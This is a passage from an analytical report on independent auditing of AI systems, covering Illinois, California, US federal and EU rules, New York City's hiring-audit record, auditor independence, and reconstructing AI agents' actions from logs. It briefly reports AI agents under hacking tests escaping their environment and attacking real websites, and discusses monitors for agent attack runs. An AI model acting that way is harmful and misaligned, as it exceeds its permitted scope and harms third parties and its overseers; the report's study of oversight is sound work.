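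The incentive to hire an IVO is much weaker than in Fathom's proposal. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The law contains no presumption that an audited company took reasonable care. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour, but calls the meaning of the quoted phrase unclear. It is also uncertain which standards will qualify. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a new state commission write both minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards". Legislators dropped both the commission and its standards. The enacted law directs the agency to consider existing standards when it decides who may be an IVO.

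The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Red-teaming a model for a developer's own research would probably fall outside this definition.

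Registered auditors may not audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They cannot seek a job with the company during the audit. According to Mondaq, they also cannot review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at that company for the matter under audit. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

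On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which set a faster schedule than the two laws required. It moved the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and ordered the auditor registry to open during 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to send the governor recommendations drawn up with national experts. The recommendations are to consider whether IVOs should work permanently inside frontier developers and verify their frameworks and risk assessments. They will also cover a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The recommendations alone would not create a general duty to be audited, which would need further legal authority. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of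 Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for future audit requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### A federal bill and a White House promise

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored in the House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would require audits nationally. It was still a bill in September 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to determine whether a developer's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The Illinois auditors will not have to judge whether protocols are adequate. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. OpenAI supports the audit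 requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

A federal audit could eventually replace the Illinois one. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state Act, if the state has designated it as suitable. The federal rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, covering both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk and its incident reporting. The incident-reporting requirement goes further than the state's own audit, which does not cover the Act's section on that subject. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would also violate Illinois law.

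The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would be very unlikely to qualify. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this one-page document on 29 September 2026. The National Law Review summarises its four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. Third, the company works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes a similar assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the findings of both and makes sure that somebody deals with them.

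The second layer closely resembles the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues proposed, and each finding goes to the board committee. But the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding", does not bind the signatories in any other way. It contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The signatories did not agree on who counts as independent, what an auditor must test or whether anyone will publish the results. A company could keep this promise with a superficial audit, and outsiders might not be able to distinguish it from a thorough one. The signatories did acknowledge that it might make sense to put the four steps into law later.

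Anthropic has also committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company without waiting for competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies do this as the first of three steps for controlling the pace of AI development. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

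An evaluator who works inside the company every day could notice things that a yearly auditor would miss, such as a test that engineers quietly dropped between audits. This arrangement is closer to Brundage and colleagues' third assurance level than to the Illinois audit, though how close depends on the contract. The evaluator is in a much stronger position if they can see every model, publish without permission and stay for a fixed term than if the company can dismiss them after an unwelcome finding.

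State law may give some of these promises legal force. Starting in 2027, Illinois forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that falsely claimed an outside auditor had approved its safeguards could therefore face a penalty for the claim, even though the accord did not legally require it to hire one.

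### Conformity assessment and inspection in the European Union

Cooley compares the Illinois audit with conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act, which checks that an AI system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The comparison is only partly right, because providers often do this check themselves. Under Article 43, providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, assess their own quality management and technical documentation, with no outside body involved.

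Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may assess the systems themselves only if they have fully applied recognised European standards. If they have not, or if no such standards exist, they need an outside assessor called a notified body. AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment the product already needs, which often involves a notified body. Providers must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. After a postponement in 2026, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

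The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model and test it against attacks. The provider can do this with its own staff. Independent experts also drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model as well. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show it another way.

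Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, either when a provider's documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, a hundred times the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, so a provider could go years without an evaluation.

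### One developer in 2028

Suppose a developer in San Francisco earned $2 billion in 2027 and trained its latest model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It offers the model in Illinois, New York and the EU. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and joined the White House Accord. If the law does not change, the following would apply in 2028.

| Instrument | What the developer has to do | Kind of commitment | If it does not |
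|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Retain an independent auditor and publish the redacted report | Duty to be audited | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Follow a published framework and report incidents | Safety duties without an audit | Civil penalties, though none for lacking an audit |
| California SB 813 | Nothing; it may hire an IVO | Rule on who may be an IVO | It has no such audit to cite in court |
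| California AB 1405 | Nothing; its auditor may register | Rule on who may audit, compulsory from 2029 | No penalty for the developer |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate its model and give the Commission access on demand | Duty to test and to accept inspection | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Have outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Promise that helps to show legal compliance | It must show compliance in another way |
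| White House Accord | Work with an outside auditor and report to a board committee | Promise | No legal penalty |

Only Illinois would require this developer to have a yearly independent audit. The developer could release a new model in March and receive the audit report in November, because the Illinois Act does not require it to delay the release until the audit is done. Under the EU Code, it would normally need outside testers as part of assessing the model's risks before release. One firm might do both jobs, but the audit would check whether the company followed its framework, while the testing would examine what the model can do.

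If the developer had earned $400 million in 2027, Illinois would not require it to have an audit. If it had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest model, none of the three state frontier laws would apply, but the EU would still presume that the model posed systemic risk.

The company with the email agent buys access to this developer's model and builds its own harness, so it would not be a frontier developer under any of the state laws, however large its revenue. An agent that drafts and sends ordinary email would not normally be on the EU's high-risk list either. If the company adapted the agent to screen job applicants, the agent would probably need a conformity assessment, which the company could carry out itself.

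## Whether audit can carry that role

The argument for making audit a main tool of AI regulation has five premises:

1. Developers' own claims about safety are not enough.
2. Outsiders can check those claims if they have suitable access.
3. Auditors can be independent of the companies that pay them.
4. There are standards to judge developers against, and enough competent auditors to apply them.
5. Auditors' findings change what developers do.

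A country could gain nothing from honest and skilled auditors if companies ignored them, so the argument depends on all five. Frontier developers in the United States will not face a compulsory yearly audit until Illinois begins requiring one in 2028. For now, the best evidence comes from audits that governments already require of other companies. New York City's audits of hiring software are especially useful because researchers have collected and checked the published reports.

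### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores or sorts job applicants and heavily influences an employer's decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is the share of one group that the tool selects, divided by the same share for the group selected at the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

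For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other sectors may differ. The students also could not see notices that employers send only to people who apply.

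The employers whose reports are missing did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, and each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others were required to.

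Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the 25 reports from 2023, 13 were followed by a new report in 2024, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. Illinois uses computing power and revenue to decide who needs an audit, so a company cannot escape the requirement by describing its internal decisions differently.

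### Developers' own claims

A developer knows its models better than any outsider does, and it has its own reasons to avoid an accident, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Lawmakers could therefore do without auditors by requiring developers to publish their own test results and fining them for false statements.

A company can choose which audit results to publish, and so mislead people without saying anything false. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), said that many hiring tools on the market, and possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups before the students began their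 search.

The interviews are second-hand evidence, and some employers publish bad results. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, so this figure is compatible with the nine in 386. Even so, the published results may not be typical of all the tools in use.

Honest companies can also be mistaken. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes how, in 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. A developer may believe that its test environment is secure until an agent leaves it. Its customers may not notice such weaknesses, and many of the people harmed could be neither customers nor employees.

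This premise is the easiest of the five to accept, but it supports checks by government inspectors just as much as checks by private auditors.

### What outsiders can check

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an auditor with only black-box access to a model may find dangerous behaviour but will have difficulty ruling it out. With access to the model's internals, auditors can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study how the model reaches an answer, and retrain it to see whether a dangerous ability remains after safety training. The paper also calls for auditors to see the developer's code, documentation and internal test results, which help them decide what to test.

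Giving auditors greater access also creates risks. The results of a test for weapons knowledge could help somebody build a weapon, and test questions that leak into training data become useless for later audits. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues therefore suggest security clearances for people who examine the internals of highly capable models (*Public vs Private Bodies*, 2024). A developer could also let auditors work on its own premises, so that the model never leaves.

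A harder problem is that nobody has a reliable method for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. An auditor with full access can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, that its records match its public statements and that a particular safeguard withstood a particular attack, but she cannot be nearly as confident that no attack would succeed. The second premise is therefore much stronger for claims about a company's conduct than for claims about its model's abilities.

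Local Law 144 also shows how easily an audit can fail for lack of data. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The auditors left these applicants out of their calculations, and Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much including them could change the results. Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 50 applicants of unknown background might all belong to it. The group's true selection rate could then be anywhere from 40 ÷ 150 (27%) to 90 ÷ 150 (60%).

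On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the known applicants, the figure would fall to 28%. Some other audits barely examined the tool. The law allows invented "test data" if there are too few real applicants, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores.

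Auditors also need access to whichever company holds the evidence. Most New York employers lease their hiring software, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data or to how its system works. The company with the email agent would have the same problem, because it buys access to another company's model. Its auditor could examine the approval step but would need the developer's help to find out why a new version of the model behaves differently.

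### Who pays the auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans and paid credit rating agencies to grade the packages. If an agency's employee refused to give a package the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor, as the policy analyst Keller Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax grading came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

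The US government had certified those agencies, much as governments would approve IVOs in Fathom's proposal. Scholl expects IVOs to do only the minimum that the government demands and compete on speed and cost, because a verifier that did more would be slower and more expensive than its rivals. Evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

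Supporters of a market expect competition to improve the science of testing, because a verifier with a cheaper or more accurate test should win clients. They rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers strict. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also argues that private verifiers would separate facts about safety from political decisions about what to do. Scholl is unconvinced by Freedman's argument, because good evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. He adds that assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, but would remove the competition meant to produce better tests.

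Under Anthropic's option of assigning the best-rated evaluators at random, evaluators would compete for high ratings rather than for clients, but the government would need to be able to tell good audits from bad ones. It would face the same difficulty in deciding when to withdraw a licence. Officials can count car accidents every year and see which private regulator has let too many happen, but AI catastrophes ought to be so rare that a lax verifier could have a perfect record until the first one. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers by repeating some of their work, as the standards board in Brundage and colleagues' design would do.

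AI audits also differ from credit ratings in scale. Rating agencies graded huge numbers of loan packages, while only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could examine every frontier audit closely. But an auditor with few clients depends more on each of them, and might lose a third of its income if it offends one large developer.

Company accounts are a more encouraging comparison, since investors rely every day on audits that the audited company pays for. These audits still fail sometimes, and the consequences for the auditor vary. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after the Enron scandal, but Scholl notes that an accounting firm used by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, was fined just $745,000. Governments also hesitate to put a large accounting firm out of business because so few remain.

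Financial audit has two advantages that AI audit lacks. Accountants work with detailed, widely accepted rules, and they can compare a company's figures with bank statements and invoices. Lenders and shareholders also want accurate audits, because they lose money if the accounts are wrong. Some AI buyers might be happy with a lenient verifier, since it would leave the developer freer to work on the features those buyers want while other people bore much of the risk.

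The conflict of interest can be reduced. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators with full editorial control over their reports. They also asked each developer to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. If several groups examined the same model, a lenient report would be easier to spot. The third premise can therefore be true, but readers have little reason to believe an audit when the company chooses, pays and can replace its auditor.

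### Public or private auditors

Governments can also make auditors independent by employing them. Stein and colleagues compared audit systems in nine areas to see when governments do this. The areas were civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, companies' annual reports, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. They scored each area on the severity and uncertainty of its risks, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information that auditors need.

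Governments did more of the auditing themselves where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market. Governments are heavily involved in auditing aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors do most of the work on annual reports and radio devices, where the potential harm is smaller and there is far too much for officials to check.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps for choosing an auditor. The first is to ask how critical the audit is. A company should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. The second is to ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Policymakers then pick the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

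For advanced AI, government staff or publicly appointed specialists would therefore run model tests that concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, and need sensitive information or access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public supervision, could examine governance and most security practices and run standard tests from the outside.

The nine cases show how governments have arranged audits, but Stein and colleagues did not measure which arrangements work best. They assume that a system works well when its auditors suit its risks. Some of their measures are also crude, such as using the number of Google News results as a proxy for public concern. Their division of work between government and private auditors is still sensible, because the areas they reserve for government are those where a lenient audit would do the most damage and a private firm would need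 the most secret information.

Their cases also support ARI's plan to begin with government examiners. In aviation and several other sectors, public bodies first learned from long access to companies' information, then wrote more standardised guidelines. Over time, private auditors took over some of the work.

### Standards and people

Local Law 144 gives auditors a very simple standard. They divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so the ratio can never be more than one. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained a ratio above one, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the basis for comparison. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Frontier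 auditors who have to decide whether safeguards against biological weapons are adequate will have much more room to disagree.

Latham & Watkins warn of a shortage of suitable firms in Illinois. James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, add that many specialist AI evaluators have research relationships with the developers they would examine. The Malackowskis founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if this profession grew.

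Proponents of mandatory AI audits respond to the shortage of qualified auditors by citing historical precedents. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed securities laws in 1933 and 1934 that built up a profession of qualified auditors instead of having officials decide which companies were sound. They argue that governments should require audits first and expect the supply of auditors to grow in response.

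Major accounting firms can probably expand into audits of AI governance as quickly as they took on the yearly audits of very large online platforms that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that in the first round of those audits, EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to expand, because they depend on a small number of specialists whom developers also want to hire.

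Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a US public body directly involved in auditing advanced AI would need hundreds of staff. The estimate is a first approximation based on staffing in comparable industries. A single threat, such as help with biological weapons, might need up to a dozen auditors to investigate. Most of the staff would probably have to be technical, as at the US Food and Drug Administration, where specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams.

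No comparable figure exists for the number of qualified evaluators available in late 2026. The 200 signatories of the September letter are a poor guide, since they include researchers who do not conduct audits. New York's experience suggests that a few firms may conduct most audits. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors there, and three of them produced more than half of the reports.

Developers can easily afford audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Funding is a bigger problem for evaluators, because a firm that depends on contracts with a few developers cannot safely hire people who need years of training. A pooled fund with a budget set several years ahead would help with both hiring and independence.

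The fourth premise is thus partly true for audits of governance and written procedures, but in 2026 it was not yet true for judgements about whether a frontier model is safe enough.

### What happens after a finding

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues reviewed audits by regulators, journalists, academics, law firms, consultancies and civil society groups. They found that only some led to the accountability the auditors hoped for. An auditor who finds a fault often has no power to get it repaired.

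Local Law 144 is an extreme case because an employer can publish an audit that shows a large racial disparity and keep using the tool. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that, according to the city's guidance, employers do not have to act on the result.

Publishing a bad result can be worse for an employer than publishing nothing. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could help rejected applicants or federal officials bring a much larger case. Wright and colleagues suspect that some lawyers advise clients to risk the fine. A frontier developer in Illinois could be similarly tempted to withhold a damaging report, which might cost it far more in court than the state's fine. But so few developers are covered that the state would easily notice a missing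 report.

New York officials also failed to enforce the duties the law does contain. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one case of non-compliance in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The city relied mainly on complaints, but three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department in charge. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department had limited technical skill and did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help.

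The department agreed to make most of the Comptroller's recommended changes. In September 2026, it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, as WilmerHale reports in *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The division will work on consumer and labour protection in general, so it may have little time for hiring audits.

The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described employers that avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the people who replaced the software could also be biased, and no auditor measures their bias.

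The EU's Digital Services Act connects a finding more closely to a remedy. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that auditors under Article 37 must assess, with reasonable assurance, whether a platform complies with all of its duties under the Act. Under the reporting rules reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the report must also recommend specific measures and a date by which the platform should comply.

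A New York employer's audit can consist of a table of ratios with no judgement. In Europe, a platform's auditor has to give an opinion, and a regulator can later check whether the platform made the recommended changes on time. The weakness of the European approach is that a single opinion has to cover many unrelated duties, so most of the useful information is in the detailed findings.

Making an audit compulsory can lower its quality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Staff may then be less willing to help the assessors make deeper changes. But if audits are voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can decline them. A legal duty with a demanding minimum seems better where the possible harm is severe.

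### Licensing, liability and inspection

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it releases a product, so the regulator does not have to persuade anyone to act on a bad finding. Aviation authorities certify aircraft this way. Licensing suits irreversible harms, but the regulator has to decide how much evidence is enough. Without an agreed standard for AI models, it could block safe models for months or approve dangerous ones because the paperwork looks complete. It would also need someone to check the developer's evidence, so licensing makes audits more powerful but does not replace them.

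Liability applies after harm occurs, so courts do not need a detailed technical standard in advance, and companies can choose the cheapest way to avoid harm. In employment, some states now rely more on liability than on audits. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI. National Law Review reports that Connecticut will also require notices instead of bias audits from October 2027, and will let courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

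This approach suits hiring, where there are many decisions and identifiable victims, although a rejected applicant may never learn that software was the cause. It is much less suitable for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, and a company has little reason to spend more on preventing losses beyond those that would bankrupt it. An audit can help with both problems by giving victims evidence and finding faults before anyone is hurt.

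Direct inspection avoids the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their auditors, but governments have limited capacity to do it. They have trouble matching AI companies' salaries and expanding quickly, and New York's experience shows that officials can overlook faults in documents anyone can read online.

The UK's Online Safety Act combines inspection with private expertise. Its regulator, Ofcom, can use a report by a "skilled person" to investigate whether an online service has broken the rules, or to understand the risks of its systems. This resembles a private audit, except that the report is written to answer the regulator's questions. The same method could help an AI regulator with strong legal powers but few technical staff.

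### When the argument holds

Audit can become the main source of evidence for AI regulation if several conditions hold. First, lawmakers must set measurable criteria for which companies need an audit, because a company that can decide for itself may conclude that it doesn't need one. The auditor's access must also match the claim she is checking. She can confirm from documents and interviews that a developer followed its release procedure, but to assess dangerous capabilities she needs access to the model's internals and to a version without its safeguards.

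The company should not both choose its auditor and control the auditor's income. Having a public body assign auditors and paying them from pooled funds would remove most of the pressure to be lenient. A second team should repeat some audits to catch careless work. For the most dangerous capabilities, government staff or specialists they appoint should do the testing.

The standard must be precise enough that two competent auditors would usually reach the same result. Where nobody can yet write such a standard, as with how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, public officials should make the decision and explain it, because a private auditor who made it would be setting policy without a mandate.

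A serious finding must also lead to a repair by a fixed date, a restriction or a penalty, and the company must lose more by hiding the finding than by publishing it. This requires a regulator with enough skilled staff to read the reports and the power to act on them. Private audit can therefore reduce a government's work, but a government too weak to inspect developers would probably also be too weak to supervise their auditors.

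The last condition is that the evidence still exists when the auditor arrives. She can retest a model today, but she can find out what an agent did last March only if somebody kept a record at the time.

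## What it means to reconstruct an agent's history

Reconstructability is the degree to which an auditor can establish from surviving records what an agent did, in what context, and who was responsible. It varies with the question. For example, an auditor may be able to prove from a log who received an email but learn nothing from it about who approved the email.

People use the word "reconstruct" for four tasks. An auditor can list events, such as the agent reading a customer's record at 14:02, querying an outside service at 14:03 and sending an email at 14:11. She can replay the run by executing it again. She can trace what an action depended on, for example whether a phone number in the email came from the customer's record or from the outside service. Or she can try to explain why the agent included the number. Even a perfect list of events may not show where the number came from or why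 the agent included it, because both sources could have returned the same number.

### Why a replay can differ from the original run

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random, so a second run can take a different path. Engineers can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, though some frontier models do not accept a temperature setting. Even at zero, a model hosted by its developer may give different outputs, which Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, attributes to rounding. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of the calculations slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the server processes together. Shah got exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

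Between March and the audit, the developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model, the customer may have a new phone number, and the outside service may return different data. A replay with live tools could send the email a second time.

The original run may have had inputs that nobody logged. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which a server retained working data from a part of the conversation that the agent had abandoned. This data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request to the model.

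Some recorders avoid these problems by storing every response from the model and the tools. In the system described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026), a replay compares each new request with the recorded ones and returns the stored response when it finds a match. An auditor can use this to check that the harness reaches the same state from the same responses, but not whether the model would respond the same way again, because the replay never calls the model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that there is no stored response to return once the agent makes a different request, so the experimenter needs a rule for requests without a match.

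*NovaFabric* (2026), which documents another recorder, calls re-running a prompt a month later "a new experiment". This is a sensible view for an auditor to take, since a rerun that produces an email containing the phone number shows only that the system can produce such an email.

### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor wants to reach and work back to the evidence it requires. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and the auditor has to supply a value for each symbol.

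| Slot | What the auditor has to establish | Condition on the system | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, action | What happened | Action recoverability | Action coverage rate, record fidelity |
| c, context | The circumstances in which it happened | Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage, gap burden |
| ν, compliance | Whether it complied with a stated rule | Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate, audit detection latency |
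| r, responsibility | Which component or person was responsible | Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness, attribution chain depth |
| σ, integrity | Whether she can trust the record | Evidence integrity | Integrity strength, verification cost |

The action metrics cover only policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and task handoffs to other agents. The action coverage rate is the share of these actions that appear in the record. To calculate record fidelity, the auditor finds the share of necessary fields she can recover for each recorded action, then averages the shares. A log that contains only the name of each action has perfect coverage but very low fidelity.

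The auditor divides the run into consecutive phases, such as drafting, retrying and approval. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of phases that she can identify from the record. Gap burden is the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time. She needs both measures because a run with one missing phase in ten has a coverage of 0.9 whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand.

The compliance metrics apply to rules that software can check. Each rule has one of three results: comply, violate or undecidable. The decidability rate is the share of rules with a result of comply or violate. Detection latency is the delay between a violation and the earliest moment the auditor could establish it from the record.

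Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain of responsibility, from the tool that acted back to the person who began the task. Chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover. When several agents produce a result together, the chain becomes a network. Shah and Kathrotia point out that technical attribution is different from legal responsibility, so even a complete chain does not settle who should pay for any damage.

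Integrity strength runs from level 0, where anyone with access can change the record undetected, to level 3, where digital signatures let an outsider verify it. Verification cost is the time it takes to verify the record.

Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if seven of these metrics reach thresholds that suit the deployment. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, describe how slow or laborious the audit will be. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and they have not yet tried the framework in a complete audit of a deployed system. A decidability rate of 1, the perfect score, needs careful interpretation because their convention also assigns it to companies with no machine-checkable rules.

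### How one missing field can defeat a rule

Nian and colleagues' main formal result is that a rule is undecidable from a record if one of the fields it requires is missing from every entry that could help to decide it. The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires all of those fields, and an auditor who combines all the relevant entries will still lack at least one.

They call this "not a deep result", but it generalizes the earlier point about missing approvals. Extra entries cannot make up for a field that the harness never stores.

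Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strong, because an auditor does not always need every field. An email without customer data complies with the company's approval rule whether or not anyone approved it, so she can judge it without the approval field. She may also have evidence outside the log, such as an interview with the employee. The proposition holds when the answer depends on the missing field and the log is the only evidence.

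In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined recorded runs from three research collections on agent safety. They found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge, and no real timestamps in any of the collections. When they tried to apply rules about approvals or elapsed time to 1,545 AgentDojo banking runs, they had to classify those rules as "unevaluable".

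They also tested a monitor that flagged risky actions, such as payments and deletions, when it found no earlier approval, treating the missing approval as proof that nobody had approved. It flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Since no approval ever appeared, the monitor was only detecting risky types of action. An auditor who made the same mistake would accuse many employees of skipping a step they had completed.

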